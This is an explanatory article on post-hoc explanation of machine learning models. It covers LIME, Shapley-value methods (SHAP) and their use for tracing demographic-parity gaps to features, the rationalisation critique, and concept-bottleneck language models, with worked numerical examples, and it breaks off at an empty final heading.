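# Explaining a trained model with a second algorithm, by feature relevance and node activation

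## What a post-hoc explanation is and why it needs a second algorithm

A post-hoc explanation of a machine learning model is an explanation produced after training, for a model that wasn't designed to be understandable. People usually produce one by running a second algorithm, called an explainer, on the trained model. The explainer returns something short enough to read, such as a list of the inputs that contributed most to an output, or a sentence about what one component of the model responds to.

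The alternative is to build a model that people can follow from the start. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes methods that aim at transparency, meaning an understanding of how the model works, from post-hoc methods, which extract useful information from a model without necessarily revealing its mechanism. Lipton adds that the distinction is not absolute. Post-hoc methods are attractive because a bank or a hospital can keep its most accurate model, however opaque, and explain it afterwards. But according to Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, these methods approximate the model's computation by other means, so their explanations can be unfaithful to it.

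### A small network that scores loan applications

Suppose a lender uses a neural network that receives three inputs, called features: income, existing debt and length of residence at the current address, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The network multiplies each feature by a weight, a number that training has fixed. During training, a learning algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs for past loans fit what happened to those loans.

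A node is a computing unit that adds up the weighted numbers it receives and turns the sum into a single number, its activation. In the loan network, the activation equals the sum if the sum is positive and zero if it is negative. Nodes at the same stage form a layer. The loan network has one layer of two nodes, A and B, between the inputs and the output, which is a credit score. The lender grants the loan if the score is 0.3 or above.

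An applicant has an income of 0.4, a debt of 0.6 and a residence of 0.2. The network computes:

- A = 2 × income − 1 × debt + 1 × residence = 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.4
- B = −1 × income + 2 × debt − 1 × residence = −0.4 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.6
- score = 1 × A − 0.5 × B = 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1

The lender refuses her. Those lines contain all eight of the network's multiplications, but she would still struggle to find a reason in them. Debt lowers A and raises B, and both changes lower the score. Together they lower it by 2 points per unit of debt, but only while B is active. If she paid off half her debt, B would drop to zero and her score would rise by 0.6. Paying off the other half would add only 0.3 more. There is also no single correct answer to what would have got her the loan, since either a debt of 0.5 or an income of 0.48 would have been enough.

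Lipton calls a model "simulatable" if a person, given the input and the weights, can work through every calculation by hand in reasonable time. The loan network is simulatable. Most networks in use are not, and Lipton points out that a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can also fail to be simulatable. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, considers an image classifier with thousands of nodes. Creel grants that a person could trace each node's response to a new picture, layer by layer, and so predict the label, but that person would still not know why the network classified the picture correctly or how much each node contributed.

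European law has reached a similar view. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The full judgment (available on BAILII) also rules out a detailed description of all the steps. It suggests that the lower court could accept a simpler explanation that tells the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The sentence about a debt of 0.5 would be such an explanation for the loan applicant.

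Explaining a model's decision takes a separate procedure, which can be very simple when the model is simple. In the United States, a lender must give a refused applicant the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, official guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes acceptable ways to pick those reasons from a credit scoring system. In one of them, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average score on that factor among people who only just passed, and gives as reasons the factors on which she falls furthest short. According to the guidance, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

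This is already a small second algorithm, but it works only if each factor has its own points. The loan network has no such points, because debt affects the score only through A and B, which mix it with income and residence. A lender that uses a network therefore needs a more complex explainer that can separate each factor's contribution.

### What explainers explain, and what access they need

Explainers are used to answer two kinds of question. The first is which inputs mattered for a given output. For the refused applicant, a reasonable answer would put debt first. The second is what a given node in the model responds to. Node B responds to debt that is high relative to income and residence, as its three weights show. In a large image classifier, the weights can't be read this way, so researchers have to experiment. Creel describes how Google researchers started from an image of random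 noise and altered it step by step to fit a network's label "dumbbell". The resulting pictures showed dumbbells, but also the forearms and biceps lifting them, which a list of correctly labelled photographs could not have revealed. The researchers suspected that the training images never showed a dumbbell without an arm attached.

An explanation can also be local or global. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as this applicant's refusal. A global one covers the whole model. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes its aim as understanding how a trained model makes predictions and which parts of it influence the outcome most. A local explanation may not apply to other inputs, even similar ones. Lipton warns that a saliency map, which highlights the pixels whose change would most affect the output, may look very different once a single pixel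 has changed. In the loan network, each unit of debt takes 2 points off the refused applicant's score, but only 1 point off the score of someone whose debt is low enough to leave B at zero. A global figure averaged over all applicants would fall somewhere in between and might describe neither of them.

The methods also differ in the access they require. Gao and colleagues separate methods that change a model's inputs and observe only its outputs from methods that inspect or alter its internal workings. For example, a phone company that buys credit scores from an outside firm may be able to submit made-up customers and record their scores, but it will rarely get to see the model's weights, and without them it can't investigate the nodes.

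Most explainers do one of four things. The table applies each of them to the refused applicant.

| What the second algorithm does | Access it needs | What it would return |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the model with a simpler one | Queries only | A formula that holds near her application: 2.5 × income − 2 × debt + 1.5 × residence |
| Shares out the output among the inputs | Queries only | A number for each feature, with a total equal to her score or to its distance from an average score |
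| Passes scores backwards through the nodes | Weights and activations | Her score of 0.1, split into 0.4 from A and −0.3 from B, then split again among the features |
| Describes activations | Activations | A phrase for node B, such as "high debt for this income and residence" |

The simpler model in the first row is called a surrogate. A relevance score, or attribution, is a number that an explainer assigns to an input feature or a node, as in the two middle rows.

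"Meta-algorithm" can cover all four, in the general sense of an algorithm applied to another algorithm. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) uses "meta algorithm" more narrowly, for a wrapper that trains a correction to an unfair model. That wrapper changes the outputs, whereas an explainer leaves the model unchanged.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

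An explanation can convince its reader and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The US guidance on credit refusals in effect puts faithfulness first, because a lender must disclose a reason such as "age of automobile" if the system scored it, even when the applicant cannot see how it relates to her creditworthiness.

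The opposite case, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, is easy to produce by accident. Lipton describes a system in which one model learns to choose actions and a second model turns the first's internal state into verbal explanations of its strategy. The developers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so it learned what a sensible player would say. The training did not guarantee that these explanations matched the reasons for the first model's moves.

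Readers cannot tell just by looking at an explanation whether it reflects how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. It is also weak evidence that users make better decisions with explanations than without. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted words had no bearing on any output.

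The Austrian customer was in a similar position. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing. But the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Austrian court saw clear signs that the information given to her was incorrect, but she could hardly have discovered this from the explanation alone. The Court of Justice held that the firm must explain the procedure "actually applied", which in effect requires the explanation to be faithful.

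Plausibility and faithfulness may still be somewhat related. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them for explanations written by language models on two tasks, with another language model grading plausibility. But the sample was small, and a correlation across models doesn't establish that a particular plausible explanation is faithful.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness against the model. When the explanation is a surrogate, they can measure how often its decisions match the original's, but a match doesn't show that the two reach their decisions in the same way. The formula in the table reproduces the refused applicant's score exactly, yet the network never computes 2.5 times her income. Creel makes the same point about LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the behaviour of a complicated one around a single case. The linear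 model accurately describes the original model's decisions in that region, but the original model doesn't reach them that way.

Ablation is a more direct test. The researcher switches off a node or removes an input and records how the output changes. If an explanation ranks debt first, removing debt should change the score a lot, and removing a feature at the bottom of the ranking should change it very little. Switching off node B raises the applicant's score from 0.1 to 0.4, enough for the loan, so an explanation in which B is irrelevant to the refusal would be false. Removing an input is less clear-cut, because another value has to replace it. Her score becomes 1.0 if debt is set to zero, but 0.7 if it is set to 0.3, supposing that to be the average among applicants. Jacovi and Goldberg also note that tests of this kind tend to rely on the assumption that each input contributes independently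 of the others. That assumption fails in the loan network, because how much debt lowers the score depends on whether B is active, which depends partly on income and residence.

A footnote in the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) notes that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that US lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for more opaque models. The bureau withdrew this circular in May 2025. It was one of the 67 guidance documents covered in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The requirement that a lender's stated reasons accurately describe the factors it scored does not depend on the circular, because it comes from older guidance.

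Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful. An explanation is shorter than the computation it explains, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking which models and regions of input an explanation is good enough for. The formula for the loan network, for example, is exact for the refused applicant and for everyone else whose data activate both nodes. For a person with her income and residence but a debt of only 0.2, it predicts a score of 0.9, while the network outputs 0.8.

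## How LIME explains one prediction with a simple stand-in model

The loan network has only two nodes, so a person can work out its local formula by hand. For a larger model, an explainer has to estimate the formula from the model's outputs. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), an algorithm that does this for one prediction at a time. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any model that turns an input into a score, because it only needs to query the model.

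### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations would help people notice a bad model, so they deliberately trained one on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. Its features came from an early layer of Google's image network Inception. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The animal's colour, position and pose made no difference.

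The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. The classifier had mislabelled two of them, a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches of each picture that contributed most to the label, and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

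| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no comparison group. Students who looked at the ten photographs a second time without explanations might also have become more suspicious, so some of the change may not be due to LIME. But because the researchers had planted the flaw, they knew what the classifier relied on and could tell that the explanations were right.

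Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a flaw that nobody had planted. A second classifier sorted posts from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and got 94% of the held-back test posts right. LIME's explanation of one post listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On a new collection of web pages about atheism and Christianity, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words did worse on the original posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the wrong one. People recruited online, with no background in machine learning, then used LIME's explanations to mark words for deletion. After three rounds, each with new people,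 the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. Each of these classifiers took just under 11 minutes of human work on average.

### From altered copies to coefficients

LIME produces an explanation in six steps:

1. Choose the prediction to explain, and divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are words. For an image they are superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels.
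2. Make altered copies of the input by removing parts at random. LIME deletes words and greys out patches.
3. Run the original model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original input. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a sparse linear model, meaning one with only a few non-zero coefficients, to the recorded outputs. Errors on heavily weighted copies count for more.
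6. Read off the coefficients. A positive coefficient means that the part raised the output, and a negative one means that it lowered it.

The linear model is the surrogate. LIME looks for the surrogate g that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the original model's output for an altered copy z, g(z) is the surrogate's output for the same copy, and π(z) is the copy's weight. The sum is small if the surrogate imitates the model well near the original input. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if the surrogate uses at most K words and to infinity otherwise, so an explanation can't use more than K words.

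Suppose a classifier gives the review "not bad film" a score of 0.9 for being positive. Three words allow eight copies, counting the review itself and an empty text. Each copy enters the calculation once, and its weight halves with every word removed. (If D² is the number of words removed, that means a σ of about 1.2.)

| Copy | Weight | Original model's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
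| not bad film | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| not bad | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| bad film | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| not film | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| bad | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| not | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| film | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| (empty) | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The best-fitting surrogate is 0.2 + 0.5 × not + 0.1 × bad + 0 × film, where each word is 1 if present and 0 if absent. In the explanation, "not" would be the main reason for the high score, "bad" would have a small positive role, and "film" would be left out.

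The fit is mediocre, with an R² (the share of the weighted variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces) of 0.59. A linear formula has only one coefficient for each word, so it can't fully reproduce the effect of "bad", which lowers the score when it appears only with "film" (from 0.6 to 0.1) but raises it after "not" (from 0.5 to 0.9).

Longer texts have too many possible copies to try, so LIME draws a sample. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception took about ten minutes.

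Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME finds the words that a model actually uses. They trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews to use no more than ten words for any review, so they knew which words LIME should find. LIME recovered over 90% of them on average. The result is encouraging, but the classifiers were logistic regressions and decision trees, which are much simpler than the models that most need explaining. They also acknowledge that LIME can't explain some model behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the tint covers the whole picture.

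### What the coefficients depend on

The width of the neighbourhood can change the size and even the sign of a word's coefficient, although the classifier stays the same. In a very narrow neighbourhood, "bad" would get +0.4, the amount the review's score drops when only that word is removed. In the table it gets +0.1. If each removed word cut a copy's weight by only 20%, the coefficient would be zero, and if all eight copies counted equally, it would be −0.05. The coefficient changes because a narrow neighbourhood measures the effect of deleting "bad" from this review, while a wide one also averages in texts where the word has the opposite effect.

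The width also affects explanations of real models. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, used LIME to explain a random forest trained on wine data. LIME's default width for tabular data is 0.75, which is given without justification. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero, and raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows mathematically that a coefficient can become zero at certain widths. According to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), LIME's coefficients for a linear model are on average proportional to the model's true slopes, but changing one setting can still make an important feature disappear from the explanation. The width seems to matter less for text when the model is linear. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that a larger width hardly changed the explanations in that case. Similarly, the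 width would not matter in the three-word example if "not" and "bad" had separate effects.

Random sampling also causes variation. A run that drew only the first four copies in the table would give "not" a coefficient of 0.8 and "bad" a coefficient of 0.4, and would fit those four copies perfectly.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) made an early attempt to measure the instability of explanations in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations. For each input, they searched for the nearby point that gave the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input. LIME's explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a small neural network. When they added slight noise to pictures of handwritten digits, the classifier's confidence barely changed, but the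 explanations did, and LIME's were among those that changed dramatically.

These results don't show that LIME was wrong each time. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable if the model isn't. In the loan network, the effect of debt on the score doubles when node B becomes active, so a good local explanation should change there too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio also doesn't separate changes caused by the new input from changes caused by a new random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cites earlier work in which LIME highlighted different patches from one run to the next.

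Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured the sampling noise separately by running LIME again with nothing changed. The original model was a random forest that used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel explained its predictions for 120 people, using 5,000 altered copies for each explanation. The two runs' rankings of the 12 features typically had a correlation of 0.944, where 1 means identical rankings. For KernelSHAP, an explainer based on Shapley values, the typical correlation was 0.997. Both LIME runs typically had the same top three features.

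LIME's shortlist was therefore fairly reliable in this test, but its exact numbers were less so. Patel also rounded people's ages to varying degrees before giving them to the model. In four of the six versions, LIME's coefficient for age changed no more than it did between two ordinary runs, so someone comparing two single explanations could not have told the effect of the rounding from noise. The typical R² was 0.545, slightly worse than in the three-word example, and a fifth of the explanations scored below 0.5.

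A stable explainer can also be inaccurate, since one that always returned the same list would be perfectly stable but useless. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three explainers on models simple enough that the correct explanation was known, and found that LIME was the least stable and the most accurate.

Many altered copies also look like nothing in the training data, so the model's response to them may be weak evidence of its normal behaviour. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that the usual sampling ignores dependencies between features. If a table has a separate yes-or-no column for every occupation, LIME can create people with two occupations or none, and Patel had to set up the data differently to prevent this. With images, the removed patches leave visible shapes. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) describe a photograph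 that a classifier labelled "band-aid". LIME did not rank the patch containing the band-aid first, and none of the eight ways they tried of colouring over patches corrected this.

Lindl and colleagues then had a second neural network fill each gap with plausible background, and the band-aid ranked highest. Their altered pictures scored 6.7 on a measure of distance from real photographs, compared with 30.5 for pictures with LIME's flat patches. But when they removed a patch containing rose hips, the network redrew the hips from traces left around the edge, and they had to enlarge the patch to remove them.

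### The rationalisation objection

As Creel noted, LIME's surrogate can match the original model's outputs without reaching them in the same way. Critics conclude that it offers a rationalisation, like a reason someone makes up after acting. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out what he considers the best version of the argument. It starts from the premise that the explainer's model computes a different function from the original and imitates it imperfectly. According to the argument, an explanation with both defects probably doesn't provide much understanding, so post-hoc explanations don't provide much.

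Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the defects are unavoidable. If an explanation matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original, so an explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one case in ten, and the reader doesn't know which.

Rudin argues that even a surrogate that matched all of the model's predictions might not explain them, because it might rely on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, with race among the features, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could use race even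 if COMPAS never did. She prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

This example is weaker evidence against LIME than it seems. ProPublica fitted its model to data on real people, whose race, age and criminal record are correlated. LIME varies each feature separately and records the original model's output. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that a feature the model ignores therefore gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. This works because varying the features separately removes the correlations between them, which also makes LIME's altered copies unrealistic.

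Rudin's alternative is to use a model that people can understand in the first place. She disputes the common belief that this reduces accuracy, at least for tables of meaningful features. One of her examples is a three-rule model that predicts arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of correct and incorrect predictions were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of those items, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain an error.

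The algorithm that found the three rules minimises errors plus a penalty for length, much as LIME does. But LIME's simple model imitates another model's outputs, while Rudin's predicts the arrests directly and is used to make the decision, so there is no second model that it could misrepresent.

Rudin suggests a law that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on the user to show that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Ribeiro and colleagues had already replied to part of this argument in 2016, when they accepted that interpretable models suit some fields but said that a linear model with five to ten features is no use for classifying text.

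### Idealised models and human reasons

Fleisher accepts that explainers compute something different from the models they explain and imitate them imperfectly, but argues that they can still help people understand those models. Scientific models have the same defects. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas molecules don't interact, yet students who learn it understand gases better. Fleisher thinks LIME's inaccuracies can help in similar ways. A linear formula is simple enough to follow, and it sets unimportant features to zero, so the reader knows to ignore them. LIME also concentrates on small changes, which a refused borrower is more likely to be able to make than large ones.

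The comparison shows that a false model can be informative, but physicists know under which conditions the ideal gas law holds and roughly how far off it will be. Most LIME explanations come without that knowledge. A feature may get a zero because it is unimportant or because of the chosen width, as "bad" would when each removed word cuts the weight by 20%. Fleisher says that explainers should meet the same standards of evidence as scientific models, and admits that they may not in many of their current uses. For instance, different explainers often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

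Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, starts from the way people explain their actions. If a council bans tall buildings, residents would learn more from the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority than from scans of the members' brains. People accept such explanations from judges and officials, whose brains are no easier to read than a neural network. Zerilli argues that a machine in the same job should normally face the same standard. An explanation is often good enough if it is brief and lets people predict the system's behaviour significantly better than chance. For the husky mistake, the explanation "snow means wolf, and this picture has snow" is enough for anyone to reject the decision.

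One weakness of this reply is that nobody knows how faithful human explanations are. Zerilli concedes that their faithfulness may be impossible to measure, which makes human practice a hard standard to apply. He also says that an explanation citing race would be valuable if it predicted a system's scores accurately, although somewhat misleading if the system used only age and criminal history. The difference matters to a prisoner contesting a score, because an appeal based on race would challenge something the system does not do. Zerilli adds that classifiers are too simple to have deceptive motives, but their owners may have such motives, and people can deliberately make explainers such as LIME produce misleading explanations.

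The objection fails as a general claim. LIME's surrogate for the husky classifier used patches of the picture, while the classifier itself used numbers from inside Inception, and the explanation still led nearly all the students to the right cue. But Rudin is still right that an explainer can be correct most of the time and give a particular person a false reason. In Patel's test, a typical surrogate reproduced only a little over half of the variation it was fitted to. Even an unreliable hint is useful to a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on snow, because the developer can edit snow into a photograph and see whether the label changes. A prisoner or a refused borrower usually can't run such a test, so Rudin's alternative is more attractive for them, provided that a suitable model exists.

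### Language models built to be interpretable

In 2018, Rudin's best evidence came from tabular data. Since then, researchers have tried to build interpretability into language models. Gao and colleagues call a model intrinsically interpretable if its readable components are part of the computation, so that changing one directly changes the output. LIME's surrogate would fail this test, because editing its coefficients has no effect on the original model.

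One approach in their survey is the concept bottleneck. The model first scores its input on a list of concepts with human-readable names, then computes its output using only those scores. The model therefore loses any useful information that the list leaves out. Many designs add a side channel for this information, which improves performance but leaves part of the output without a readable explanation.

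In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs language model with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They first had to create the list of concepts, using software that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled over a trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. A concept module sits just before the model's output stage, where each possible token receives a score. That score is an exact sum of contributions from the named concepts and a remainder, so users can see how much each concept added and can strengthen or suppress it.

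Steerling-8B's design also deals with one of LIME's problems, which is that removing a word to see how much it mattered can give a model unfamiliar input. Steerling-8B learned by filling in masked tokens, so a text with missing words resembles its training data.

The concept module accounts for 4% of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it across a thousandfold range of computing power, and report that it caused a small loss of efficiency that stayed constant with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and passed less of their output through the remainder. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The models differed in training as well as in design, so this comparison alone can't show how much of the gap is due to interpretability.

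Steerling-8B is much less transparent than a model made of three rules about age and prior offences. Its users can see exactly how the concepts produced an output, but the concept scores come from a large neural network that is as hard to follow as any other. Rudin's proposed law would not force developers to adopt such a model, because the law applies only where the interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods are, and developers of language models could now report the accuracy of Steerling-8B.

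## How Begley and colleagues traced unfairness to input features

LIME's coefficients do not have to add up to the output they explain. For the review "not bad film", they added up to 0.8, while the classifier's output was 0.9. This matters little for finding the main reason for a prediction, but an auditor who wants to know how much each input contributes to a model's scoring women lower than men needs shares that add up to the whole difference. Begley and colleagues calculated such shares with Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members.

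### Dividing one prediction among the inputs

A player's Shapley value is the amount that the player adds on joining the team, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join:

φ(i) = Σ (|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here n is the number of players, and the sum runs over every coalition S (a set of players, possibly empty) that excludes player i. The value function v gives what each coalition would earn on its own, so the last bracket is the amount i adds to S. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which the members of S come before i and everyone else comes after.

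Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into an explainer called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP treats the input features as the players and divides among them the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output. To find a coalition's value, SHAP fixes the features in the coalition at the person's values, varies the other features and averages the model's outputs.

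Suppose a model estimates the probability that someone earns more than $50,000 a year. It has two inputs, married (m) and long working hours (h), each 1 for yes and 0 for no:

f = 0.1 + 0.4m + 0.1h + 0.2mh

Half of all people are married, half work long hours, and the two are independent. For a married person who works long hours, the coalition values are:

| Features kept | Average output |
|---|---|
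| None | 0.40 |
| Married | 0.65 |
| Long hours | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Marriage raises the output by 0.25 if it is added first and by 0.30 if it is added after hours, so its Shapley value is 0.275. Hours raise the output by 0.10 or 0.15, so their value is 0.125. The two values add up to 0.40, the difference between this person's output of 0.80 and the average of 0.40.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties. Local accuracy means that the average output plus the features' numbers must equal the model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's number must not fall. LIME uses weights chosen by rule of thumb, so it can violate local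 accuracy or consistency. Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make LIME's kind of regression return Shapley values, and called the method KernelSHAP. For "not bad film", Shapley values give 0.35 to "not", −0.05 to "bad" and 0 to "film". These add up to 0.30, the difference between the review's score of 0.9 and the empty text's 0.6.

The proof assumes that someone has already chosen the value function, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. So it doesn't settle what "letting the other features vary" should mean, and most of the disputes over SHAP are about that choice.

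### Dividing a gap between two groups

Begley and colleagues kept Shapley's formula but changed the quantity it divides among the input features. In their main case, that quantity is the demographic parity difference, the average prediction for one group minus the average prediction for the other. A model satisfies demographic parity if its predictions are statistically independent of a protected attribute such as sex or race.

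They first multiply each person's prediction by a weight:

g = f(x) × (−1)^a / p(a)

Here a is 0 or 1 depending on the person's group, and p(a) is that group's share of the population. The weight is therefore positive for group 0 and negative for group 1, and it depends on the person's true group even if the explainer alters the inputs. Begley and colleagues calculate Shapley values for g and average them over everyone, and these averages add up to the demographic parity difference. For a single feature, the result equals its average SHAP value in group 0 minus its average SHAP value in group 1.

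In the income example, let the two groups be equally large, with 70% of group 0 married and 30% of group 1, and let working hours be unrelated to group. There are four kinds of people:

| Person | Output | Share for marriage | Share for hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married, long hours | 0.80 | 0.275 | 0.125 |
| Married, shorter hours | 0.50 | 0.225 | −0.125 |
| Unmarried, long hours | 0.20 | −0.275 | 0.075 |
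| Unmarried, shorter hours | 0.10 | −0.225 | −0.075 |

Marriage contributes an average of 0.25 to the prediction for married people and −0.25 for unmarried people. Its average contribution is 0.10 in group 0 and −0.10 in group 1, while the contribution of hours averages zero in both groups. The average prediction is 0.50 in group 0 and 0.30 in group 1, and marriage accounts for the whole gap of 0.20, although group membership is not one of the model's inputs.

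Begley and colleagues' method explains the gap between the groups' average predictions, which can differ from the gap in decisions. If a lender accepted everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it would accept all the married applicants and no others. It would therefore accept 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, a gap of 40 percentage points, which is twice the gap that the method explains. The method's total matches the gap in decisions only for a model that draws each decision at random with the predicted probability.

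Demographic parity is only one definition of fairness. Equalised odds requires predictions to be independent of group among people with the same true outcome. In the income example, the average prediction for people who earn more than $50,000 would have to be the same in both groups, as would the average prediction for people who earn less. Conditional demographic parity allows differences between groups that a chosen legitimate factor explains. Begley and colleagues adapt their method to both of these definitions by changing the weights and the set of people they average over.

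The choice of fairness definition matters. Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou (2020), in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning*, note that a developer can reduce a gap in favourable outcomes by altering outcomes at random. Equal treatment of those who deserve a favourable outcome, however, may leave the overall gap as large as before. Hickey and colleagues link SHAP to fairness differently from Begley and colleagues. In their proposal, an outside auditor fits a model to the original model's scores, with group membership as an input. The original counts as "explicably fair" if the SHAP value of membership does not differ between the groups. Hickey and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee fairness by the usual statistical measures, whereas Begley and colleagues' shares add up to one of those measures by construction.

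### Marital status and sex in the income data

Begley and colleagues tested their method on the Adult dataset, US census data used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. After cleaning, the data had 45,222 rows and 12 input features, including age, occupation, marital status and sex. The original model was a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 nodes, and sex was the protected attribute. Twelve features form 4,096 coalitions, so Begley and colleagues estimated the Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. They filled in the missing features with values from other people in the data.

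They also divided the model's accuracy among its input features, measuring accuracy as the average probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other feature, but it was also a major source of unfairness. A developer can use both scores to consider whether marital status improves the predictions enough to justify its effect on the gap, but the scores don't determine the answer.

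A second version of the model no longer used sex directly. It made the same prediction as the first on over 98% of the test cases, and the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The fairness score for sex dropped to zero, while the scores for marital status and relationship rose. The relationship column records a person's place in the household, and entries such as "husband" and "wife" reveal the person's sex. An auditor who checked only the score for sex would have concluded that the model was no longer unfair.

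Begley and colleagues correctly conclude that nobody can hide unfairness from their explanations by changing individual scores, because the scores must add up to the gap between the average predictions for men and for women. But anyone with the predictions can calculate that gap without Shapley values. The method adds a breakdown of the gap by feature, and this breakdown changed a great deal between two models with nearly identical predictions.

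### Adding a correction to an unfair model

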